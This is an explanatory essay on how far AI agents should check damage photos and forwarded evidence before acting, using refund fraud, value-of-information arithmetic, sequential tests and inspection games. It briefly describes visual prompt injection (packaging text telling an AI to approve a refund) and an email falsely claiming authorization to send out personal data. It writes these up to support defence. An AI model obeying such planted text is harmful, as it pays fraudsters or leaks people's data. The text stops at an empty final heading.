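# How much AI agents should check images and forwarded evidence before acting on them

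## Why should the amount of checking depend on the action?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Much of the evidence agents act on comes from someone else, often as a picture. For example, a shop's support agent might receive a photograph of a broken item and a request for a refund. A shop that would refund $20 based on the photograph might want more checks before refunding $5,000 based on the same photograph.

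DigitalGenius' *How to deal with damaged item queries automatically*, a software vendor's guide for online shops, describes a system that asks the customer for a photo or video and uses AI to verify the damage. The shop can pass the result to staff or automate the refund as well. The vendor also suggests that a shop might skip the check for a loyal customer with a clean record, or for a very cheap item. Some shops may therefore already base the amount of checking roughly on the money at stake.

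### The parts of the decision

A refund is a *consequential action*, a tool call that changes something outside the agent. Looking up the order is not, because it leaves the shop's records unchanged. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Evidence to Action*, where they test tool-using agents, and include refunds among their examples.

Each consequential action depends on *premises*, the facts that must be true for the action to be right. For the refund, these include that the item arrived broken, that this customer bought it and that nobody has already refunded it. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) offers a test for which facts count. A fact counts if changing it, while the user's instruction and the tool's rules stay the same, would change the right decision between allowing the action, asking about it and blocking it. By this test, the crack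 in the vase counts but the colour of the table under it doesn't.

Information the agent gets from the photograph is *perceptual evidence*, as is information from screens, video and sound recordings. *Forwarded evidence* is a claim, file or approval that reaches the agent through another person, agent or tool. One case can involve both. If a warehouse clerk passes on the customer's photo with a note that the damage is genuine, the agent has to interpret the photo and decide how far to trust the clerk's note.

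A *check* is any step taken before acting to find out whether a premise is true. Comparing an order number with the shop's records takes almost no effort. Other checks take time and strain customers' goodwill. When a customer of the linen company Boll & Branch sent photos of torn sheets, staff asked to see the damage on a video call and the customer never responded, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026). The company, which sells duvet sets at $489, may also start to require that customers return goods for inspection before it pays. An agent that remains in doubt can *abstain*, meaning it refuses the proposed action or passes it to a person.

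An agent needs evidence about the specific thing it is acting on, and it needs that evidence before it acts. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. Reading $49.99 on one charge does not tell it the amount of another, even if the two later turn out to match. A refund made before checking is still unsupported if it later proves justified. Refusing at once is no better by this standard if the agent could have found out the answer first.

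*Stakes* are the loss if the agent acts on a false premise. In the refund example they follow the item's price fairly closely, but they also depend on *reversibility*, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo the action. A $5,000 store credit that the shop can cancel next week puts less at risk than $5,000 sent to a bank account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The company sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made those classifications, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different among agents that pay refunds.

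### How the evidence can fail

The agent may misread the photograph. It may mistake a shadow across a vase for a crack, or read an 8 in the order number as a 3. This can happen without anyone lying, and the customer may not know that anything went wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a captioning error only produces a wrong answer, but when a model controls tools, misreading a field on an invoice can trigger an action.

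Evidence can also be accurate but out of date. The customer's photo accurately shows the broken vase, but the shop has since sent a replacement, so the photo is no longer evidence that the shop owes the customer anything.

Evidence can also be forged or reused from elsewhere. One of the Boll & Branch photos carried an AI watermark, and the rip did not look like frayed cotton. The bag maker Bogg received a photo it had already seen from the same customer, now with a tear added. Fraudsters also copy genuine photos of damage from review sites, which takes no AI, and some now fabricate shipping receipts and police reports to support a claim. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the use of fake damage photos on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. However, Modern Retail's sources said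 that AI-made images were not the most common method of return fraud, and Bogg was seeing them only a couple of times a month.

The size of a single refund can understate the stakes, as a Chinese case shows. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, described a man who used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds on goods worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the fruit, which was sound. A court in Hunan province convicted him of fraud. The claims averaged roughly 160 yuan, small enough for a shop to approve each one with little checking, even though the losses added up over repeated claims.

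Finally, the picture may contain instructions for the agent. For example, someone may use small print on the packaging to tell any AI system reading it to approve the refund in full. This is *visual prompt injection*, which means placing content in an image or on a screen to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

### Obeying a command and believing a falsehood

Evidence that fails in these ways can cause harm in two ways: the agent may obey a command that someone planted in the material it reads, or it may believe a false premise and then act as its own rules prescribe. Zhang and colleagues call these the instruction path and the false-precondition path. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a similar split between hidden instructions and content that misleads an agent's reasoning.

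A filter that searches for planted instructions would find nothing in the photographs of torn sheets, which contained no reported command. If the shop's policy is to refund goods that arrive torn, an agent that believes the photographs can pay without breaking any rule. Misread or outdated evidence can lead to the same mistake without an attacker, so even perfect protection against hostile commands would leave the shop paying some claims it should not.

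OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about text. The company found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deceit. Detecting them is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a support worker who can give refunds and whom some customers will mislead. Because the worker's judgement won't be perfect, the employer also limits how much money the worker can hand out.

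A single message can combine a command with a false claim. In an example that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email told an assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an external system, and added that the assistant had full authorization to process such profiles. An agent that had learned to ignore orders from strangers might still have believed the claim about authorization.

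### How sure is sure enough?

Long before AI agents, Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the strength of evidence a scientist needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his examples from industrial quality control, we would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He saw the same choice in statistics, where a researcher who adopts a 5% significance level accepts, as he put it, being wrong once in twenty times, and no theory determines that figure.

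The $20 refund is a belt buckle in this sense, and the $5,000 refund is closer to the drug.

One objection is that belief should depend only on the evidence. A photograph of a cracked vase is equally good evidence of the crack however expensive the vase was. Rudner anticipated a version of this objection, in which scientists only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. He replied that scientists who report a probability are already accepting a hypothesis, which is that the probability has that value.

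In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because no single verdict can suit everyone who will act on it. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but too low to inoculate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which of them will get the injection. Jeffrey would give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each weigh it against the harm that active virus could do to their patients. He admitted that this requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, which he did not claim to have.

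Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can change what a person knows. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) describes a host who puts peanut butter sandwiches on the left of the fridge and nearly identical nut-free ones on the right, then learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. Some philosophers hold that the host may no longer know which sandwiches are safe. Evidentialists answer that the host has the same evidence and knowledge as before, but should now act differently.

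An agent can decide on the refund without settling that debate, because the evidentialist and Jeffrey both allow the stakes to affect when to act. Jeffrey's division is also useful to the agent, which can first estimate how likely it is that the item arrived broken and then decide separately whether that estimate is good enough for this payment. Separating the two steps takes some care when people may lie. A fraudster gains more from a $5,000 claim than from a $20 one, so the size of the request may be evidence about the sender.

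*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for AI agents, though about stored text rather than images. Its example is a shipping address that an agent saved sixty days ago. The address came from the user, nothing contradicts it, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, it should go ahead, because checking again would be more trouble than a mistake. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it cannot. A score based only on the address is the same for both parcels, so the agent cannot use it to decide which one to hold back. A score for how genuine a damage photo looks has the same limitation.

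Always checking and never checking are simple policies that ignore the action. An agent that always checks wastes staff time and customers' patience on claims where a mistake would cost less than the check, while one that never checks risks paying the largest claims based only on a picture.

Honest customers would bear much of the burden of constant checking. Modern Retail cites an estimate by the National Retail Federation and the returns company Happy Returns that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent. If the rate is similar for damage claims, most of the people asked to join a video call or post back a heavy parcel have done nothing wrong.

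An agent that checks everything can still take harmful actions. Wang and colleagues ran simulated tasks that used text tools and stored memories, with a *gate*, software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows, holds or blocks each proposed action. The rate of harmful actions was 66.67% when the gate let everything through and 23.67% when it ran every check first. The tasks included premises that no check could settle, and checks that returned noisy or contradictory answers. In such cases an agent sometimes has to abstain, however many checks it has run.

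Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University whom 肖 quotes, recommends a middle course between the two policies for online shopping platforms. Software would make the first review of ordinary small claims. A person would review claims that involve large orders, new accounts or customers who often ask for refunds, and would compare the seller's shipping video, the original product pictures and the courier's records before deciding.

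## When is a check worth what it costs?

Wu's middle course doesn't set the size above which a person looks at a claim, or the size below which nobody needs to. Decision theory offers a way to calculate these limits, starting from the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after a check, before deducting the cost of the check.

### Information that would not change the decision

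Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper, using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The lowest bid wins, and the company does not know what its rivals will bid. How much should it pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid?

The company works out the expected profit from its best bid without the spy. Then, for each figure the spy might report, it works out the expected profit from its best bid given that figure, and averages these profits according to how likely each report is. The difference between the average and the profit without the spy is the most it should pay for the report. If the company would submit the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report is worth nothing to it, however much uncertainty it removes.

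Howard's spy knows the answer exactly, but few real sources do. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000, a reprint of their 1961 book) developed techniques for applying this kind of reasoning to samples, which give only partial information. The calculation is the same, except that some doubt remains after each result.

As an illustration, suppose 5% of the damage photographs sent to a shop are false, meaning that the item did not arrive damaged as shown. Paying a false claim costs the shop the amount of the refund. Abstaining costs it $10 in staff time and goodwill, whether or not the customer was honest. If the agent pays a $20 claim unchecked, the expected loss is 5% of $20, or $1. At $200 the expected loss is $10, the same as the cost of abstaining. Without a check, the agent should therefore pay claims below $200 and abstain above that.

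A perfect check would let the agent pay every genuine claim and abstain on the 5% that are false, for an expected loss of 50 cents. On a $200 claim, this saves $9.50. The saving doesn't grow for larger claims, because the agent could abstain for $10 without the check. So no check on these photographs is worth more than $9.50, even for a $5,000 claim.

Now suppose the shop has a $1 check that passes 90% of genuine photographs and fails 90% of false ones. Of 1,000 photographs, 950 are genuine and 50 are false. The check passes 855 genuine photographs and 5 false ones, and fails 95 genuine and 45 false. A photograph that passes therefore has a 0.58% chance of being false (5 in 860), and one that fails has a 32% chance (45 in 140). Most of the customers whose photographs fail are honest, because honest customers far outnumber dishonest ones.

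On a $20 claim, paying after a failed check has an expected loss of about $6.43, which is less than the $10 cost of abstaining. The agent would pay whether the check passed or failed, so the shop would waste the dollar it spent on the check.

### Why a check does not make a payment safer on average

A designer might score each possible check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the agent's proposed action. Wang and colleagues prove that this score is always zero before accounting for the resources the check uses, and negative afterward.

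For example, paying a $100 claim has an expected loss of $5 before any check. That falls to about $0.58 if the claim passes the check and rises to about $32.14 if it fails. Claims pass 86% of the time and fail 14% of the time, so the average expected loss of paying after the check is 0.86 × $0.58 + 0.14 × $32.14, which is still $5.

This holds for any action and any check. Suppose R(b, a) is the expected loss of action a given beliefs b, and b′ is the agent's beliefs after it sees the result of a check. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the average of R(b′, a) over all possible results equals R(b, a). A good result lowers the estimated risk of paying, but the possibility of a bad result exactly offsets this. An agent that checked only when this score was positive would therefore never check anything.

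An agent can avoid this problem by comparing the best decision available before the check with the best decision available after each result. On the $100 claim, an agent that can change its decision abstains when the photograph fails the check, and loses $10 instead of $32.14. Its average loss is then $1.90, made up of $0.50 from false photographs that pass and $1.40 from abstaining after failures. The average loss without the check is $5, so the check is worth $3.10, and the shop gains $2.10 after paying for it.

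Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that a check only reveals facts, but some checks also change the situation. The Boll & Branch customer who never responded to the request for a video call may have abandoned a false claim, in which case the request stopped the fraud without producing any evidence about the sheets.

### From acting to checking to abstaining

Wang and colleagues then ask how the best choice changes as the stakes rise and everything else stays the same. Their Proposition 1 covers an agent with one doubtful premise and one available check. Acting on a true premise costs nothing. The proposition uses these symbols:

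| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the premise is false, before any check | 0.05 |
| θ | Loss from acting on a false premise | The amount of the refund |
| κ | Cost of abstaining | $10 |
| c | Price of the check | $1 |
| r | Probability that the check gives the right result, above 0.5 and the same for true and false premises | 0.9 |
| π | Probability that the check confirms the premise | 0.86 |
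| p⁺ | Probability that the premise is false after the check confirms it | 0.0058 |
| p⁻ | Probability that the premise is false after the check refutes it | 0.32 |
| θ₁, θ₂ | The stakes at which the best choice changes | $53 and $1,520 |

Three of these follow from the others by Bayes' rule:

- π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r)
- p⁺ = p(1 − r) / π
- p⁻ = pr / (1 − π)

According to the proposition, the agent should act at once when θ is below θ₁, check when θ is between θ₁ and θ₂, and abstain without checking when θ is θ₂ or more. If the check is too expensive, the middle range is empty, so the agent either acts or abstains without checking.

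The proof compares the cost of deciding without a check with the cost of checking first. The first is the smaller of θp and κ. The second is c, plus the smaller of θp⁺ and κ weighted by the probability that the check confirms the premise, plus the smaller of θp⁻ and κ weighted by the probability that it refutes it.

When θ is below κ/p⁻ (a claim of about $31 in the refund example), acting is better even after a refuting result. When θ is above κ/p⁺ (a claim of $1,720), abstaining is better even after a confirming result. The check cannot change the decision in either case, so its value is zero. Both θ₁ and θ₂ must lie between κ/p⁻ and κ/p⁺.

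For refunds between $31 and $1,720, an agent that checks the photograph pays if it passes and abstains if it fails. The check costs $1. The agent also loses the whole refund, θ, in the 0.5% of cases where a false photograph passes, and $10 in the 14% of cases where a photograph fails. The expected cost per case is $1 + 0.005θ + $1.40, or $2.40 + 0.005θ.

Paying without a check costs 0.05θ. The two are equal when 0.045θ = $2.40, so θ₁ is $53.33. Abstaining costs $10, which equals the cost of checking when 0.005θ = $7.60, so θ₂ is $1,520. The expected cost of each option at several amounts looks like this:

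| Refund | Pay without checking | Check first | Abstain without checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 | Pay |
| $100 | $5.00 | $2.90 | $10.00 | Check |
| $200 | $10.00 | $3.40 | $10.00 | Check |
| $1,000 | $50.00 | $7.40 | $10.00 | Check |
| $5,000 | $250.00 | $11.00 | $10.00 | Abstain |

The check isn't worth making on the largest claim, because the agent would have to abstain even if the photograph passed. A photograph that passes still has a 0.58% chance of being false, which on a $5,000 claim is an expected loss of about $29. The agent can still refer the claim to a member of staff, who may have better ways to investigate it.

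The check is most valuable at $200, where it is worth $7.60 and an agent without it would be indifferent between paying and abstaining. Above $200, its value falls steadily to zero at $1,720. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which demand for checking can rise with the stakes and then collapse.

A more accurate check mostly helps with larger claims. If the check is right 99% of the time, a false photograph passes in 0.05% of cases and the check rejects 5.9% of photographs. Checking first then costs $1 + 0.0005θ + $0.59. This equals 0.05θ when θ is about $32, and $10 when θ is $16,820. Improving the check's accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the first limit by about $21 and raises the second by more than $15,000.

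With a perfect check, the first limit is $30 and the second disappears, provided the check costs less than (1 − p)κ. Here that is $9.50, the same ceiling as before. If a perfect check costs more, the agent should abstain on large claims without checking.

### When do higher stakes justify more checking?

The upper limit of $1,520 depends on the assumption that abstaining always costs $10. This is reasonable if abstaining means handing the claim to an employee who spends the same time on each one. It is less reasonable if abstaining means refusing to pay, because an honest customer who loses $5,000 has a much stronger reason to complain, sue or shop elsewhere than one who loses $20.

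Suppose instead that abstaining costs 10% of the amount claimed, θ. Paying without a check still costs 5%, which is less, so an agent with no check should always pay. An agent with the 90% check pays $1 for it, loses 0.5% to false photographs that pass, and loses 1.4% by abstaining after failures (14% of 10%). Checking therefore costs $1 + 0.019θ, which is less than 0.05θ when θ is above about $32.

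If abstaining costs 10% of the amount, there is no upper limit on the size of claim worth checking. Paying a claim that passes the check carries an expected loss of 0.58% of the amount, which is less than the cost of abstaining whether the claim is for $500 or $500,000. More generally, checking is the best choice for every sufficiently large claim if abstaining costs a fixed share of the amount between about 0.6% and 32%. There is also no upper limit if abstaining costs $10 plus 1% of the amount.

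The cost of checking may also rise with the amount claimed. A customer probably minds a week's wait more for $5,000 than for $20. If checking costs a fixed share of the amount, and abstaining still costs 10%, the amount doesn't affect the decision to check. The agent should check every claim if checking costs less than 3.1% of the amount, and none if it costs more.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) analyses a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. Each time the agent looks inside a box, the prize shrinks to a fraction γ of its previous value. The paper proves that the agent should commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and should otherwise look in the most likely remaining box. If γ is 0.9, an agent that is 95% sure should commit and one that is 85% sure should look. The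 size of the prize doesn't affect this decision, because the amount lost by looking grows in proportion to the prize.

Proposition 1 also holds p fixed while θ rises, although larger claims may attract more fraud.

A real check also usually has separate error rates for valid and invalid inputs, and these affect different parts of the decision. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects an agent's shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones.

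A hypothetical photograph check with the same error rates would be worth using on refunds from about $51 to $3,605. If the two rates were swapped, so that the check caught 90% of false photographs and flagged 4.2% of genuine ones, the range would be about $41 to $1,630. The upper limit depends mainly on missed fakes, because each one costs the whole refund. False alarms cost $10 each and matter more for small claims.

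The most dependable part of Althoubi's program checks a command's syntax and whether the program it names exists. It raised no false alarms but caught only half of the errors. A photograph check with the same error rates would be useful for claims from $50 to $350. It might suit a small shop's everyday claims, but it would miss too many fakes to justify paying a $1,000 claim.

Higher stakes justify more checking only if the check could change the decision, the resources it takes grow more slowly than the stakes, and a favourable result would leave so little risk that acting is better than abstaining. If the last condition fails, higher stakes are a reason to use a better check or hand over the decision.

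### Checking one step at a time

An agent often has several checks available and can look at the result of one before deciding whether to run the next. The theory of this problem dates from the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on it at the US government's Statistical Research Group. Abraham Wald solved it by treating testing as a sequence of decisions, and published the work in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

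In Wald's method, the tester collects one observation at a time, compares how well two hypotheses explain everything seen so far, and stops once the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

In an example from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a wrong decision in either direction costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The example is purely statistical, but if we read its two hypotheses as a genuine claim and a false one, the shop would pay once the probability that the claim is genuine reaches 79.4%, refuse once it falls to 25.6%, and keep checking in between.

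When the loss from paying a false claim doubles from 25 to 50, the shop needs more certainty to pay and less to refuse. It now pays when the probability that a claim is genuine reaches 89.9%, and refuses when that probability falls to 30.2%. The share of false claims it pays falls from 17.6% to 7.0%, but the share of genuine claims it refuses rises from 9.5% to 13.6%. In this example, most of the extra checking falls on honest customers, because the average number of observations rises from 3.84 to 5.73 on a genuine claim and only from 2.88 to 3.16 on a false one.

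The penalty for each observation also matters. When QuantEcon doubles it from 1.25 to 2.5, the average number of observations falls from 3.34 to 1.49. Above 4.24, the best policy is to decide immediately, even though the penalty for a mistake is still 25.

The refund example also changes if the shop can run two checks. Suppose each costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, abstaining costs a flat $10 again, and the errors of one check are unrelated to the errors of the other. The same arithmetic, worked backwards from the second check, gives these plans:

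| Refund | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below about $40 | Pay without checking |
| $40 to $169 | Check once and pay after a pass. After a failure, check again and pay if the second check passes |
| $169 to $391 | Check once, pay after a pass and abstain after a failure |
| $391 to $11,680 | Pay only after two passes |
| Above $11,680 | Abstain without checking |

On a $100 claim, the second check is for photographs that failed the first, because the failure is more likely to be a false alarm than a fake and abstaining would cost more than another dollar. On a $5,000 claim, it is for photographs that passed, to catch fakes the first check missed. An agent limited to one check should abstain on the $5,000 claim, but an agent allowed two should use them.

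All this depends on the checks making unrelated errors. If the shop runs the same image detector twice on the same file, it may get the same wrong answer twice, and the upper limit would stay near $1,520.

Two checks can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone. Suppose a $500 refund depends on two premises: that the item arrived broken and that nobody has already refunded it. Each premise has an independent 10% chance of being false, and a perfect check of either one costs $1. With no checks, there is a 19% chance that at least one premise is false, so paying has an expected loss of $95 and the agent should abstain, which costs $10.

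If the agent confirms only that the item was broken, there is still a 10% chance that the shop has already paid. The expected loss is $50, and the agent should still abstain. The same is true if it checks only the payment records. Neither check alone can change the decision, so an agent that evaluates them one at a time will run neither.

An agent that plans for both checks has an average cost of $3.80 instead of $10. It runs the second check only if the first is favourable, so it spends an average of $1.90 on checks. It has to abstain in 19% of cases, which adds another $1.90.

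Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in a gate they built on this theory. When no single check seems worthwhile, the gate looks two steps ahead for a useful pair of checks. In their simulated text tasks, this raised the share of safe actions that the gate allowed from 17.0% to 100%. The gate allowed no harmful actions with or without lookahead. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213 units, so the gate without lookahead had kept that cost low mainly by declining actions it could have confirmed were safe.

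Looking further ahead takes more computation, because each possible result of one check leads to a new choice among the rest. But it may save money on checks. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 simulated cases with several premises and checks to compare an exact planner, which considers every sequence, with a policy that looks one step ahead. The exact planner used more than one check in 38.35% of cases, compared with 6.8% for the one-step policy, yet it spent less on checks overall (2.547 units against 4.007). It could start with a cheap check and buy a more expensive one only if the first result warranted it.

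### The numbers that are hard to get

To calculate any of the limits so far, a shop needs to know the share of false photographs, the accuracy of the check, the losses and the cost of checking. Few shops will know all of these.

The range of refunds for which the 90% check is worth using depends heavily on the share of photographs that are false. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the range would be about $231 to $7,920. If it were 14%, the estimate cited earlier for fraud in retail returns generally, the range would be about $25 to $491. The best way to handle a $100 or $1,000 claim would therefore depend on a figure that a shop may be unable to measure, because it may never learn which of the claims it paid were false.

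An agent could estimate the probability itself, but its estimates are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that claims it holds with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. Ding and colleagues asked a language model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they adjusted the model's stated confidence using earlier answers they knew to be right or wrong, the gap fell to 0.029.

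Wang and colleagues found that poor calibration can make a gate almost useless. When their gate used an agent's raw confidence, it ran no checks and allowed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. With calibrated estimates and the full set of fitting data, it allowed them in 0% of cases. However, calibration needs past cases with known outcomes. Neither experiment involved judging photographs.

Agents seem to have more trouble estimating these inputs than reasoning from them. Ding and colleagues found that even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the best policy in the box puzzle when they gave it the probabilities. In more realistic tasks, where agents had to look up facts or read data files, models without such estimates often failed to balance the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake.

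In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the probabilities and use them to decide when to ask the user a question. In one task, a correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, while each question carried the same penalty. The agent kept asking questions for longer when making a diagnosis. Across varying penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

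The method did worse when the penalty for asking was highest. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash where each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. If its estimates are accurate, an agent that asks only worthwhile questions should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The models were also less well calibrated on medical diagnosis than on guessing animals, so their estimates were less reliable where the stakes were higher.

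Misjudging a check's accuracy also costs the most when the stakes are high. Suppose the shop believes its check is right 99% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. It will check a $40 claim that it should have paid without checking, which wastes about 60 cents. It will also check a $5,000 claim and pay if the photograph passes, which has an expected cost of $27.40, compared with $10 for abstaining.

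The losses are hard to set because they include more than the refund, as the repeated durian claims showed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out damaged reputations, harm to people further down the line and delayed effects. Without measured consequences or a written policy, someone has to choose the losses by hand, and nobody notices when a poor choice moves the boundary between acting and declining.

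A check takes time as well as money, and the delay can matter much more than the fee. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, which they describe as a simplification. A customer might willingly answer one question but give up at the fifth.

Suppose a video call is right 90% of the time and costs the shop $8 in staff time and lost goodwill. If abstaining costs a flat $10, the call is never worth making, because it is worth at most $7.60. If abstaining costs 10% of the claim, the call is worth making on every claim above about $258.

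## What if the sender is trying to deceive the agent?

The calculations so far assume that a fixed share of photographs is false, whatever the shop does. That is roughly right for honest mistakes and outdated pictures but not for fraud, because more people will send false photographs if word spreads that a shop has stopped checking them.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compared two everyday choices. Someone without an umbrella can treat rain as a probability, because the weather doesn't respond to their plans. A driver thinking of speeding faces police who can respond to how people drive. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the police like the weather.

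Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. The early work concerned arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line, while the other side may tamper with the pool being sampled. By 2002, when Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, the applications included auditing and insurance.

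### How often must the shop check?

Suppose a customer is thinking of sending a fake photograph. Let g be the customer's gain if the shop pays, L the penalty if the shop catches the fake, s the chance that a check catches it, and q the share of claims the shop checks. The shop catches the fake with probability qs, so the customer can expect to make

(1 − qs)g − qsL

Cheating stops being profitable when this falls to zero, which happens at

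q = g / (s(g + L))

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same result in different symbols. If the refund is $200, a check catches 90% of fakes and the penalty is equivalent to $1,800, the shop has to check 11% of claims. If the penalty is only $50, the shop has to check 89%.

If there is no penalty, the formula gives 111%, so even checking every claim would not deter the customer. One fake in ten would still get through, making each attempt worth $20 on average. With this check, a penalty below about $22 can't deter a $200 fraud, however often the agent uses it.

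A large penalty can make up for a poor check. If L is $1,800, a check that catches only one fake in ten would be enough, provided the shop ran it on every claim.

An agent can use the formula without knowing what share of photographs are false, but it needs a value for L, which varies a great deal between senders. An employee who fakes a receipt may lose a job, but the lawyer Wang Jialin told Xiao that a shopper whose account is closed by a platform may just open another.

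### How much fraud remains?

The shop has its own calculation to make. Let p be the share of claims that are fake, c the price of a check and θ the shop's loss when it pays a fake claim. A check saves the shop psθ on average, so it is worth making only if psθ is more than c. The shop is indifferent when

p = c / (sθ)

With a $1 check and a $200 refund, the break-even fraud rate is 0.56%, or one claim in 180. If fraud is rarer than that, checks cost more than they save, so the shop would rather stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. If fraud is more common, the shop would rather check every claim. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, is for the shop to check 11% of claims (with L at $1,800) and for 0.56% of claims to be fake.

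In these formulas, how often the shop checks does not depend on its loss, and the amount of fraud does not depend on the cheat's penalty, because each side's behaviour has to balance the other side's incentives. Tsebelis concluded that a larger penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the amount of crime.

For refunds, the cheat's gain and the shop's loss usually rise together, so larger claims do need more checks:

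| Refund | Share to check if L is $1,800 | Share to check if L is $50 | Fraud that remains if checks can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.2% | 32% | 5.6% |
| $200 | 11% | 89% | 0.56% |
| $1,000 | 40% | Cannot deter | 0.11% |
| $5,000 | 82% | Cannot deter | 0.02% |

The deceiver's gain can also be very different from the company's loss. Suppose someone forges a manager's approval so that an agent releases a confidential price list, which the forger sells for $200 and which costs the company $20,000. If L is $1,800, checking 11% of such requests removes the profit, just as it does for a $200 refund. But a forger who acts out of spite doesn't care about profit and would succeed at least 89% of the time. The formula gives only the least checking that deters people who are after a profit, so the company may need to check more to catch everyone else, including people who make honest mistakes.

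### Does the balance hold in practice?

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the theory to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare and risks the fine, so the best share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. The actual share in Munich was close to this. In theory the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. People trying to deceive a shop could avoid its checks in the same way if the checks were easy to predict.

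In the Munich model, the share of passengers who don't pay their fare depends on the fine because the transport company keeps the money. The fraud rate is independent of the penalty only when the party that checks doesn't collect it.

The balance also assumes that both sides adjust precisely to each other. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated people who copy whoever seems to be doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles. In smaller ones, everyone eventually ended up behaving the same way by chance, and high penalties made it more likely that crime died out. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked well, while those in between worked least well. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference.

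A shop can lose less than it does in the balanced outcome if it commits to a fixed rate of checking. In the balanced outcome, a $200 claim costs the shop an average of $1.11 in checks and fraud, whatever the penalty. If customers believe that the shop will always check slightly more than 11% of claims, those who calculate whether cheating is worthwhile will stop, and the shop will spend about 11 cents per claim on checks. With a penalty of $50, it would spend about 89 cents. The shop then has to keep checking even though it finds almost no fraud, which may be easier with software than with staff.

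The calculation so far assumes that false alarms cost nothing. If each refusal costs the shop $10 and the check flags 10% of genuine photographs, as in the earlier refund example, the share of claims that must be fraudulent before checking a $200 claim is worthwhile rises from 0.56% to about 1.2%. False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms hurt the honest party too, honesty becomes less attractive, so a check has to miss fewer violations to deter cheating. In his model, an inspector who can credibly announce a policy should accept just enough false alarms to make cheating unprofitable.

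### Free retries

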